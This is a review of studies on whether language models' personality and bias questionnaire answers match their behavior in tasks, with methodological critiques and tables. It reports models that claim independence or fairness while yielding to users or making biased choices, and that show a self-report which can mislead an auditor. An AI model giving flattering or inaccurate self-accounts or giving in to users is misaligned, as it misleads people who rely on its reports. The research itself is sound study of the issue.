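Han and colleagues interpret their results as a dissociation between how models describe themselves and how they act. That conclusion follows only if the associations found in people are the right standard for models. In people, these associations can depend on motives. Extraverts may take more risks because they enjoy rewards, and agreeable people may go along with others to keep the peace. The expectation that agreeableness goes with sycophancy comes partly from research on how candidates try to impress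 interviewers.

Training can break that association. A developer that wants a warm assistant that also corrects its users will reward both warmth and disagreement. If this succeeds, the model can accurately report high agreeableness and still keep its answer when a user objects. Han and colleagues would score this as a mismatch. Even if questionnaire scores predicted behavior perfectly, this method would count them as a total failure if the relationship ran in the opposite direction from the human one.

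The design also lacks the most important entry in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, the correlation between scores for the same trait from different methods, because no trait in the study has both a questionnaire score and a task score. Neither the card game nor the sycophancy task measures extraversion or any other BFI trait, so every association is between different traits measured by different methods. Campbell and Fiske expected those correlations to be the lowest in the matrix. A researcher could test the self-reports directly by asking models how often they change their answer when a user disagrees, then comparing the replies with how often they actually change it.

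A single task also captures only a small part of a broad trait such as agreeableness, so a fair test would average behavior over many different tasks, as it would with people.

The findings are still a good argument against the usual reason for giving a model a Big Five questionnaire, which is that decades of research connect people's scores to what they do. If those connections don't hold in models, a high conscientiousness score doesn't justify any prediction about a model's work, even if the score is accurate in some other sense.

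### Questionnaires and tasks on the same trait

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, come closer to a same-trait comparison. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task. The correlations with task behavior cover 16 models because one didn't follow the task instructions.

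For sexism, each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph. A script used word lists to count terms that people use more often for men, such as "leader", or for women, such as "warm". For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to users who said they were white or Black, and the score was the difference in average prosperity between the two sets of neighborhoods. For morality, GPT-4o judged whether a model's advice on everyday dilemmas upheld care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

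Questionnaire scores had either a weak positive correlation with behavior in the tasks or a negative one. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, and some were strong, so the models with the most biased outputs tended to have the least biased questionnaire scores. Within a model family, the larger models often scored lower on the racism questionnaire but made more unequal neighborhood recommendations.

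Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, whereas a request for a letter does not. A larger model may recognize such statements more reliably and may also encode more information about who lives in which neighborhood. This would produce a negative correlation between the two measures across models, even if they were not directly related.

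The letter score has a flaw that could affect its ranking of models. The list of words associated with women includes "him" and "her" but not "his". "I recommend him and his work" therefore contains one listed word, and "I recommend her and her work" contains two. The score for each list is a ratio of odds:

odds = listed words / all other words

score = odds in women's letters / odds in men's letters

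(for lists associated with men, the ratio is inverted). Suppose a model describes Kelly and Joseph identically, and 2 percent of the words in every letter are listed words other than pronouns. If "her" makes up another 4 percent of Kelly's letters and "him" another 1 percent of Joseph's, the score is (.06/.94) / (.03/.97), or about 2.1, though an unbiased model should get 1. Averaging this with four other lists that show no difference still gives 1.2. A model could then rank as more sexist because it uses pronouns more often and names less often. The housing task doesn't have this problem, so its negative correlation is better evidence.

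Jung and colleagues report good convergent validity, but they use the term for correlations between different questionnaires. Sexism correlated with racism at .47, endorsement of authority with benevolent sexism at .43, and fairness with hostile sexism at −.37. These match findings in people, but in Campbell and Fiske's terms they are correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They are stronger than the weak correlations between each questionnaire and its task, so the questionnaires fail the discriminant criterion that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Shared response bias could account for part of the .47, because reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B was the worst case, keeping only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

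A Google Research study has the closest match in content between questionnaire and tasks. It compared 25 models' self-reports on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness with the advice they gave. The researchers reworded statements from human questionnaires to describe how a model advises people, for example that it recommends putting oneself in another person's shoes. They then generated 16 scenarios from each statement, each with one option that fits the statement and one that goes against it. After three people checked each scenario, 2,262 remained. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

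Each model gave advice in its own words 20 times per scenario, and an LLM judge matched each answer to one of the two options. Ten people also chose an option in each scenario. For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers kept only scenarios in which fewer than 70 percent of people chose the same option. When one option is obviously better, a cautious adviser and an impulsive one should give the same answer. The Iceland trip would not qualify, because all ten people preferred to wait.

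A model's self-report on a trait often failed to predict how it ranked against other models on that trait in the scenarios. This is strong evidence because people had checked that the statements and scenarios match in content. The main comparison plots each trait separately and gives no correlation coefficient. It doesn't compare different traits, so it tests convergence but not discrimination.

### Differences in level and in rank

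Google Research also reports that every model rated itself below the midpoint on impulsiveness, while most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios. These results can't be compared directly, because a rating of 3 out of 7 and a rate of 60 percent are on different scales. The scenarios are also close choices by design, and a model usually gives the same advice every time it sees one, with average agreement above 90 percent even where people are evenly divided. A slight leaning toward the impulsive option could therefore appear as 20 impulsive answers out of 20. The disagreement in how the models rank is stronger evidence of a mismatch between self-reports and behavior than the disagreement in level.

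Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to put questionnaire scores and task behavior on a common scale in *ActTraitBench*. They wrote short decision tasks, each meant to measure one facet of a Big Five trait; trust and anxiety are two such facets. The respondent picks a number from 0 to 99, such as the amount of money to share, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 rates the number and explanation together from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjust the ratings to match the distribution of human scores.

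The researchers kept only the 11 tasks that correlated significantly with the matching self-reports in 47 or 94 Chinese-speaking participants, with correlations from .21 to .54. This answers the objection that a task might be unrelated to the trait even in people, but the correlations are probably somewhat too high because the same data were used to select the tasks. Questionnaire scores and task behavior can also agree more easily here than in a card game, because the judge sees the respondent's explanation and some of the questionnaire's own items. The task score therefore depends partly on how respondents describe their reasons.

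The researchers measure disagreement as the squared difference between the self-report K and the decision score D, averaged over the five traits:

gap = [(K₁ − D₁)² + … + (K₅ − D₅)²] / 5

The average gap is .445 in people. Among the 14 models, it ranges from .189 for Qwen3 1.7B to 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5, and it is .283 for GPT-4o and .505 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thirteen of the models report less neuroticism than their decisions suggest. This difference is largest for GLM-5, which scores 1.08 on the questionnaire and 3.39 in the tasks.

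A model can have a small gap without describing itself well. Yang and colleagues point out that Qwen3 1.7B has the smallest gap because nearly all its scores are close to the middle of the scale. Testing whether self-reports distinguish one model from another requires correlations, which can be calculated from the published averages for the 14 models.

| Trait | Correlation between self-report and decisions |
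|---|---|
| Extraversion | −.17 |
| Agreeableness | −.10 |
| Conscientiousness | .45 |
| Neuroticism | −.42 |
| Openness | .07 |

The average correlation across the five traits is −.03. In 94 people, the corresponding correlations were .38 to .56. With 14 models, a correlation has to reach about .53 to be statistically significant, so none of the five is reliable on its own. Nine of the models also come from two developers. Leaving out Qwen3 1.7B weakens the correlation of .45 to .35 and the correlation of −.42 to −.20.

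The same averages show how poorly the self-reports separate the traits.

| Pair of traits | Self-report | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | .90 | .28 |
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | −.73 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | −.89 | .40 |

Models that describe themselves as agreeable also describe themselves as conscientious and calm, which fits a general tendency to give a good impression. Their decisions in the tasks don't follow this pattern, and the two correlations with neuroticism change sign. Self-reported agreeableness also correlates more strongly with conscientious decisions (.60) than self-reported conscientiousness does (.45). When Yang and colleagues tested people, the methods mostly distinguished the traits, but the questionnaire fails that test in models.

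In their persona test, behavior followed the assigned persona more closely than it did in Han and colleagues' test. They told the models to act as someone with a score of 4 or 2 on a trait. A model that ignored the instruction and stayed anywhere between those values would miss the two targets by an average of 1.0 point. The 14 models missed by about .44 points on the questionnaire and .59 in the tasks. In 12 models, the questionnaire answers matched the persona more closely than the task decisions did, but the decisions clearly followed it too. The difference from the sycophancy result may come from the tasks, since each one targets the trait named in the persona and invites an explanation in which the model can mention that trait.

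Yang and colleagues also narrowed the gap through prompting. When a model first had to state its personality, identify the traits relevant to the situation and plan a consistent response, the average gap fell by 21 percent. On seven models, a simple reminder of the persona produced most of this improvement. Part of the gap under a persona may therefore arise because the model doesn't apply the persona description when it generates a response.

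### Profiles within one model

A model's answers in ordinary use are open-ended, and scoring them for personality is error-prone. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by instead measuring the probability a model assigns to replies that other people have already linked to a trait.

The replies come from a dataset with 104 real requests, such as appeals for advice, and five possible replies to each. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and on ten basic values, such as security and power. A reply counts as an expression of a trait if people who score higher on that trait identify with it more (a correlation of at least .30). The model's score for trait c is

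score(c) = average over requests s of [average of log P(r | s) over the replies r linked to c]

where P(r | s) is the probability that the model would write reply r to request s.

Song and colleagues calculated these scores for eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the ten values by questionnaire score and by reply probability, and did the same for the five traits. The table shows the average rank correlations.

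| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires | .74 | .77 |
| Longer questionnaire and reply probabilities | .31 | .26 |
| Shorter questionnaire and reply probabilities | .28 | .11 |

These correlations are calculated across traits within one model. They show whether a model that reports more openness than extraversion also favors open replies over extraverted ones, but not whether the model that reports the most openness favors open replies more than other models do.

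Results for single models are very uncertain. With five traits, the rank correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of .5, so the range from −.50 to .90 in the second row of the Big Five column is weak evidence of which models describe themselves well. The averages are more informative, and the difference between the first row and the others was statistically significant for both values and traits.

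The probability scores also depend on a reply's length and wording. If a model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability of .3, a 40-token reply has a log-probability of −48 and a 60-token reply has one of −72, whatever they express. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average log-probability per token, and the difference between the rows remained. But some replies may still be more probable for every model because they use common phrases or conventional advice, which would push all models toward the same ranking of traits. Comparing different models on the same trait would remove this effect, although eight models are too few for a precise result.

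Among the people in the dataset, questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, even for participants whose answers hadn't been used to link replies to traits. The questionnaires and replies are therefore related in people, so the weak agreement between them in models isn't simply a result of comparing unrelated materials.

Song and colleagues also tested discriminant validity within each method by checking whether items on the same trait get similar scores and differ from items on other traits. Questionnaire scores showed this pattern, but reply probabilities did not. One reason seems to be that questionnaire items make their purpose obvious. When the researchers reworded the items to hide which trait they measured, the models' answers became less consistent. Some of the apparent stability of traits in questionnaires may therefore come from models detecting what an item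 is about and answering accordingly.

### Agreement in the five studies

The cases in the table are the units across which each study compares scores. The correlations for Yang and colleagues are those calculated above from their published averages.

| Study | Traits | Compared with questionnaires | Cases | Agreement | Are different traits kept apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Big Five, self-regulation | four laboratory tasks | 27 runs of each of 12 models | 52% of significant associations in the human direction | not tested; no trait measured both ways |
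| Jung and colleagues | sexism, racism, morality | letters, housing recommendations, advice | 16 models | weakly positive to strongly negative | no: different questionnaires agree more than questionnaire and task |
| Google Research | empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness, impulsiveness | advice in matched scenarios | 25 models | ranks often differ | not tested in the main comparison |
| Yang and colleagues | Big Five | 11 decision tasks | 14 models | −.42 to .45, average −.03 | mostly in people, not in models' self-reports |
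| Song and colleagues | ten values, Big Five | probability of replies | ten values or five traits within each of 8 models | .28 to .31 for values, .11 to .26 for traits | in questionnaires, not in reply probabilities |

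## When self-report and behavior agree

In most comparisons without personas, models answered the questionnaire and did the task in separate conversations, and several studies compared a broad trait score with one narrow act. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that both choices could hide real agreement. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), they asked models what they intended to do in a particular task and then had them do it in the same conversation. On three of the four tasks, self-report and behavior correlated at .40 on average, close to what psychologists find in people. When the two took place in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed reliable positive agreement.

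### Questions about one specific act

The questionnaire follows the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, a person's intention to do something is the most direct cause of their doing it, and that intention depends on three beliefs. *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* defines attitude as whether a person regards the behavior favorably, subjective norm as the social pressure the person perceives, and perceived behavioral control as how easy or difficult the person expects the behavior to be.

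Each intention item names an act, a setting and a period of time. For example, "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently in the Columbia Card Task" covers only the next 20 rounds of the game. A respondent who endorses this item and then turns over 25 cards per round has answered it incorrectly. By contrast, a Big Five item asks whether the respondent is someone who "worries a lot", and a worrier might turn over many cards or few.

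Questions this specific predict people's behavior fairly well. Reviews cited in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* found that intentions explain 18 to 23 percent of the variance in behavior, equivalent to correlations of .42 to .48. In a meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner, described in *Healthcare professionals' intentions and behaviours*, the explained variance was 31 percent for self-reported behavior and 20 percent for observed behavior. The lower figure, equivalent to a correlation of .45, is the fairer standard for language models because the tasks record what a model does. Still, about 47 percent of people who intend to act fail to, according to research by Sheeran cited in *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*.

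### The design

The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The four tasks resemble those in the earlier *Personality Illusion* study: a card game, moral dilemmas with a dissenting user, factual questions with confidence ratings, and word association. The experiment had eight versions, covering every combination of three choices with two options each.

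| What varied | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | planned behavior | Big Five |
| Conversation | questionnaire and task in one conversation | questionnaire and task in separate conversations |
| Source of differences within a model | 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed | 30 personas |

Each planned-behavior questionnaire asked about one of two strategies. In the card game, these were loss-averse and gain-seeking play, and in the dilemmas, they were independent judgment and deferring to the user when uncertain. The behavior score measures how well the model's conduct fitted the questionnaire's strategy. With 27 settings and two strategies, each model had about 54 pairs of scores per task. The researchers correlated the two scores within each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

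### Agreement within one conversation

The table shows the average correlations when the questionnaire came just before the task. The researchers compared intention with behavior on every task, and on three tasks they also used the belief they considered most relevant.

| Task | Intention | Other belief |
|---|---|---|
| Card game (risk-taking) | .22 | .14 (perceived control) |
| Moral dilemmas (sycophancy) | .47 | .19 (subjective norm) |
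| Confidence ratings (honesty) | .56 | .67 (attitude) |
| Word association (bias) | −.59 | |

The first six correlations average .40, and adding the bias task lowers the average to about .25. The corresponding correlations for the Big Five range from −.09 to .07.

Models differ widely around the average of .40. Across all seven correlations, Claude Haiku 4.5 averages .75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages −.53. Both of Haiku's correlations for honesty are .97, far higher than one would expect between any questionnaire and a short task.

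Such extreme values probably arise because the pairs of scores cluster. On every task except the card game, the researchers' scatter plots show two separate clouds of points, one for each strategy. When a model's scores form two tight clouds, the correlation is close to 1 or −1, and its sign depends only on whether the model's behavior better fits the strategy it endorses more. In that case, the 54 pairs provide little more information than two pairs would.

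The published interval for intention and sycophancy, .39 to .53, is too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent. A second analysis that allows for dependence among scores from the same model gives a standardized slope of .53, with an interval from .09 to .98. The card game was the only case where behavior also followed intention gradually within each strategy, and the correlation there was just .22.

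The human correlations of .42 to .48 are also calculated across people, so they are not directly comparable to the .40, which is calculated within models.

### Was the Big Five given a fair chance?

The comparison gives the planned-behavior questionnaire advantages other than specificity. A statement about following a gain-seeking strategy can also act as a suggestion to follow one, which Big Five items don't contain. The researchers also collected only one Big Five profile per setting, so there were no opposite strategies to produce two clusters of points. They acknowledge the asymmetry and argue that naming the target behavior is exactly what they wanted to test. But a specific question that models answer before the task could predict behavior well because it is specific or because it works as an instruction, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

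The Big Five scores were also too unreliable to predict much. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire under the same settings in another conversation, the scores correlated with the earlier ones at only .01 to .10. Even with a reliability of .10, a score can't correlate with anything above about .32. The analysis depended on differences between settings, and those differences did not repeat. The researchers rule out measurement noise because the items on each scale correlate well with one another, but that shows only that the items agree on one occasion.

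Personas removed this problem for openness, whose scores then had a test-retest correlation of .61. Even within one conversation, openness still correlated at only .21 with behavior in the card game, −.08 in the honesty task and .09 in the bias task. This is better evidence that broad traits predict these acts poorly.

### What happened in separate conversations

In the next version, the model answered the questionnaire in one conversation and did the task in another, where it could not see its answers. The table gives the strongest questionnaire score for each task. The last two columns show how well self-reports and behavior in the separate conversations correlated with those in the shared one.

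| Task | Agreement, same conversation | Agreement, separate conversations | Self-report repeats | Behavior repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the agreement disappeared because models behaved differently when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. Their self-reports were fairly similar in both conversations, but their behavior in one had no relation on average to their behavior in the other (last two columns).

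Models changed their answer to match the user on about 0 percent of dilemmas after a questionnaire about independent judgment, 43 percent after one about deferring when uncertain, and 55 percent with no questionnaire. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost completely reversed their behavior depending on which questionnaire they had answered. An auditor who asked these models whether they would keep their own judgment, and then tested them in the same chat, would conclude that they hardly ever give in to users.

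The correlation is close to zero in separate conversations because models that defer on 55 percent of dilemmas fit the deferring strategy slightly better than the independent one, regardless of their self-reported preference.

Honesty looks more durable, but the average of .53 depends on a few models. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations of .97, .95 and .86, while seven others had correlations of .15 or less. A model could also use both honesty strategies (reporting calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable) or neither, so a high score is harder to interpret. The researchers call honesty a provisional case.

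Averaged over the tasks, only Llama 3.3 70B (.66) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) had reliably positive correlations between self-report and behavior in separate conversations. Four models had reliably negative ones, from −.14 to −.29. These averages include the bias task, where negative correlations are common, so somewhat more models could show agreement on the other three tasks.

### The inverted result on bias

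On the word-association task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias behaved less consistently with that intention. The correlation hardly changed when the self-report and the task were in separate conversations, so Kocielnik and colleagues count it as a lasting relationship. They compare it to compensatory effort in people, in which someone motivated to suppress a bias may show as much of it as before, or more.

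The result doesn't need any such process, only a model that reports fair intentions but behaves with bias. Suppose a model rates its intention to categorize words without bias at 6 out of 7 and its intention to use fast intuition at 3. It then makes stereotyped pairings 90 percent of the time, whatever the questionnaire asked. Its behavior fits the unbiased strategy at .10 and the intuitive strategy at .90. The strategy with the higher intention rating has the lower fit, so the correlation is strongly negative, although the model's bias never changed.

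The evidence fits this simpler account. Behavior on the task was nearly identical in the two kinds of conversation, and the questionnaire's strategy hardly affected it. Shifts in intention between the two strategies correlated only .16 with shifts in the raw bias score. If stronger intentions produced more bias, this correlation should have been stronger.

Theory also did not clearly predict the inversion. The researchers included the task partly as a check, expecting intentions not to predict word associations because these lie outside deliberate control. In people, self-reported and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation of about .15 to .25. A negative correlation is little support for a theory that is compatible with a positive, zero or negative one. The inversion was also nearly absent in Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini, so an auditor could not reverse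 the self-reports and trust the result. The bias task is best counted as a stable disagreement between what models report and what they do.

### Personas steady the self-reports

Random differences between settings might be too weak to give a model a consistent identity, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 short descriptions of characters, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. They used the same persona in both conversations.

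Self-reports became more repeatable, with the correlation between conversations rising from .53 to .67 for intention and from .62 to .76 for attitude. Their agreement with behavior in separate conversations did not improve in the same way.

| Task | Settings | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .53 | .38 |
| Card game | .12 | .10 |
| Sycophancy | −.07 | .09 |
| Bias | −.66 | −.63 |

No model that lacked reliable agreement gained a positive correlation. The two that already had one became less consistent, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from .66 to .50 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from .65 to .40. So unsteady self-reports were not the main obstacle to agreement.

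However, these personas were a weak test of whether a shared identity can produce agreement. Being a discus thrower doesn't imply how many cards to turn or how to report confidence, so a model has to invent the connection, and it may invent a different one each time. In the studies that assigned personalities, the prompt named the trait and the task gave the model a clear chance to show it. A closer test would give characters a history of reckless or careful choices and check whether both the self-reports and the play in the card game matched it.

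In people, too, behavior changes less than intentions do. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* describes experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intentions led to only small-to-medium changes in behavior. Unlike the effect in models, the human effect does not depend on having the questionnaire in view.

### Three explanations for agreement

A model's answers can match its later behavior in the same conversation for at least three reasons.

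The first explanation is that the model's earlier answer primes its later behavior. A language model generates each response from everything already in the conversation, including its own statements. If it has already committed to independent judgment, holding firm is the natural continuation.

The wording of a prompt could also change both self-report and behavior. A questionnaire that mentions a gain-seeking strategy 13 times might make a model endorse the strategy and turn more cards, even if its answers didn't affect how many it turned. A persona or system prompt could do the same.

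The third possibility is that training shaped both how the model describes itself and how it behaves. Only this one involves something like a trait, because the common cause is part of the model and would persist in the next conversation.

| Explanation | Same conversation | Separate conversations, shared persona or system prompt | Separate conversations, unrelated neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
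| Earlier answer primes the act | agreement | none | none |
| Shared prompt wording moves both | agreement | agreement | none |
| Training shaped both | agreement | agreement | agreement |

All three predict agreement in the first column, so a high correlation there can't show that a model has a lasting trait. This study gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations but with the same system prompt, so it belongs in the middle column. The prompts were mild, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so they probably explain little of the remaining agreement on honesty, but the design can't rule out a larger effect.

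The sycophancy results clearly fit one of the first two explanations, and part of the effect appears even when the questionnaire names no strategy. After a Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither dilemmas nor independence, models gave way on 17 percent of dilemmas instead of 55 percent. In the card game, they turned an average of 13.2 cards after the Big Five and 8.9 with no questionnaire. Answering questions about itself seems to change what a model does next, even when the questions are unrelated to the task.

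Researchers could edit the transcript to test whether the model's answers prime its later behavior or the questionnaire's wording influences it. They would keep the questionnaire but replace the model's ratings with opposite ones before starting the task. If behavior changed to match the new ratings, the answers would be responsible. If it stayed the same, the wording would be the likelier cause.

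### Can one internal change move both?

A correlation between a model's self-reports and its behavior cannot show whether the two share a cause inside the model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for such a cause with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it generates a response. They applied the same steering during questionnaires and risk tasks in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If a single disposition controlled both self-reports and behavior, steering toward risk should have shifted both.

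A direction's source largely determined whether it changed self-reports or behavior. Directions built from descriptions of risk-takers or Big Five profiles changed self-reports more than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but changed behavior in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on self-reports. Their effects were also largely limited to the task they were built from. Directions built from the card game kept, on average, only 7 percent of their effect in a balloon task, and those built from the balloon task also lost most of their effect in the card game. In people, too, behavior in one risk-taking task is only weakly related to behavior in another.

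Directions built from task instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible, mostly pushed the model toward bigger numbers. They seemed to change both self-report and behavior, but only 32 percent of the effect on behavior remained after the researchers removed components related to surface features such as large quantities.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that moved behavior with one that moved self-report. When both pointed toward the same level of risk, behavior and self-report shifted together in 91 percent of cases. When the researchers reversed one direction, the two moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, depending on the model, so a model could report more caution while taking more risk. The researchers conclude that "output agreement alone is weak evidence of a shared disposition", since two unrelated directions can produce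 it.

The experiment covers one trait in small models, and it shows which interventions can change an output, not what changes outputs in ordinary use. Training may also create a connection between behavior and self-description that steering did not find. The researchers cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking without being trained on self-descriptions, as the third explanation predicts. However, that training was a large, deliberate change to one model, and ordinary differences between assistants may be too small or too mixed to have such a clear effect.

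### Agreement within a model does not rank models

The correlations of .40 and .53 are within-model, so someone choosing between two assistants cannot use them to judge whether the one that reports more caution is actually more cautious.

Kocielnik and colleagues also estimated relations between models, but their scoring makes the estimates for planned behavior hard to use. A model's average self-report combines its answers about two opposite strategies, so in effect it measures response bias. A model that strongly favors caution can get the same average as one that strongly favors risk, and a model that agrees with everything gets the highest average.

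The behavior scores also cancel out. Suppose a model's play in a separate conversation fits the loss-averse strategy at .8 and the gain-seeking strategy at .2. Its average is .5, the same as for a model with the opposite habits. This probably explains why the between-model coefficients in separate conversations are .00 for the card game, the dilemmas and the bias task. These coefficients don't show whether the more cautious models gave the more cautious self-reports.

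The Big Five estimates do not have this problem, and some are large. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game (a standardized coefficient of .63 in the expected direction). But of the eight relations the researchers tested between a trait and a task, four went in the expected direction and four went the opposite way. One of the four that went the opposite way, between openness and bias, was also statistically significant. Results this mixed across 11 models give little support to the researchers' suggestion that self-reports can still help people select a model.

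The same data could provide a better test. For each model, researchers could subtract its endorsement of the gain-seeking strategy from its endorsement of the loss-averse one, then correlate the difference across models with the number of cards turned in a separate conversation. Subtracting would remove the effect of a general tendency to agree, and using a separate conversation would prevent priming. With 11 models, however, the correlation would have to reach about .60 to be statistically significant.

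## What low agreement implies about the traits and the tests

A low correlation between self-report and behavior means something is wrong with the questionnaire, the behavioral measure or the idea of the trait, but it doesn't show which. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, made this point about any two tests of the same construct, their term for an attribute inferred from test performance. Campbell and Fiske similarly concluded that when two methods fail to converge, possibly neither measures the trait adequately, one measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing.

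They also reprinted data from a test that may have measured something other than what its label said. In a 1955 study, 125 people invented conversations for pictures of groups, and observers recorded how the same people behaved in role play. Opinion-giving in the invented conversations correlated at .53 with disagreement in the role play, while disagreement in the invented conversations correlated with it at only .23. A researcher who saw only the .23 might have discarded a useful test because it was mislabeled.

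### Four explanations

The oldest explanation for low agreement in language models is that questionnaires written for people don't suit them. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) argued that a reliable test must give the same result when the order of the answer options changes, and that models answer without regard to the situation in the question. Sühr and colleagues also criticized the use of human tests in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). Contreras summarizes such critiques as saying that models tend to agree with everything, and that their answers don't form the five groups of items that define the Big Five in people. Adding up a person's answers about worry, moodiness and tension makes sense because people who report one usually report the others. If that isn't true of models, their totals may not measure anything.

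Another view is that models learn in training to describe themselves, and that this behavior is separate from the behavior they describe. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They split the main component from the earlier study of 45 questionnaires into two scales, one covering warmth, absorption and meaning, and the other covering distress, loss of control and personal flaws. They then compared 67 open models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Warmth scores rose in 62 of the 67, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distress scores rose by only .04 on average, but some changed greatly, and one Qwen model's score fell from .47 to .08.

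The models with low distress scores could still express distress. Among 41 assistants, the quarter with the lowest scores endorsed distress items at .19 when answering as themselves and .47 when answering as a typical person. The quarter with the highest scores endorsed them at .54 and .58. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that self-reports mainly reveal response policies shaped by training.

The test format may explain part of the change after post-training, because the untrained models could only output a number while most assistants answered in a chat. The study has no behavioral measure, so it can't show whether training that reduces claims of distress changes anything else. A self-description that comes from training can still be accurate if developers also train the model's behavior to match.

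The third explanation is that models have tendencies tied to particular situations but no broad traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* suggests that current models may not encode broad human traits strongly enough to affect specific tasks. Its sycophancy results fit this explanation, because how often models gave in to users depended on what came earlier in the conversation. A model might refuse many chemistry questions and few legal ones, with no general caution behind either habit. Campbell and Fiske discuss the physicist Percy Bridgman's extreme version of this position, in which every way of measuring something defines a separate concept. They thought psychologists should require only some convergence between methods.

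Finally, stable traits may exist but be hard to detect with short or noisy tests. Human raters and LLM judges largely agreed about Contreras's 25 models, so the models differ in ways that observers notice. But both groups rated answers to the same 20 prompts, so their agreement doesn't show that the differences carry over to other situations. Even a real trait could be hard to detect from a single act. If any two cautious acts correlate at .05 across models, the average of five acts has a reliability of .21, and the average of 100 has a reliability of .84. If the acts are unrelated, averaging more of them won't produce a reliable score.

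### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what a new between-model matrix should look like under each explanation. "Matched questions" ask about the same habit the behavioral measure records, such as adding warnings the user didn't request.

| Correlation | Human questionnaires don't fit | Self-description is trained separately | Tendencies depend on context | Traits exist but tests are weak |
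|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human questionnaire and behavior | low | low | low | low, rising with more acts |
| Matched questions and behavior | high | low | high only within one situation | rising with more acts |
| Observers and behavior on other topics | high | high | low | rising with more raters and acts |
| Behavior on two different topics | high | high | low | rising with more acts |

All four explanations predict a low correlation between a human questionnaire and a single task, so the many studies that compare only those two measures can't distinguish between them. The first two differ only in what they predict for matched questions. The last two make different predictions for a study with hundreds of acts, but not for a small one.

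The low agreement in Contreras's study is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because many of the study's questions didn't closely match what the raters judged.

A model might also answer matched questions wrongly because it has no information about its own habits. Researchers could test this by showing each model a sample of its past answers and repeating the questionnaire. Agreement should improve if the model lacked that information, but change little if it was repeating a fixed self-description learned in training.

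The right explanation could also differ from trait to trait. Campbell and Fiske compared the self-ratings of 124 clinical psychology students with ratings by teammates who had lived with them for six days. The ratings correlated at .46 for assertiveness and .43 for talkativeness, but −.07 for self-centeredness.

### Does the trait have to exist?

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. Cronbach and Meehl look for evidence of validity in a network of relations. They imagine a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but not with social class or career goals. Anxiety is then the better interpretation because it explains which measures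 the test correlates with and which it doesn't.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, set a simpler and stricter condition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but they are not what makes it valid.

Scores on the distress scale are reliable, differ from warmth scores and fall with model size among assistants, though not among models without post-training. Plisiecki and colleagues describe these results as a network in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, and that network supports reading the scale as a measure of how willing a model is to claim distress. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, the scale would be a valid measure of distress itself only if models had distress and it caused their answers, and these correlations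 don't show that. Plisiecki and colleagues don't claim that the scale measures distress, and they recommend it only for auditing how models present themselves.

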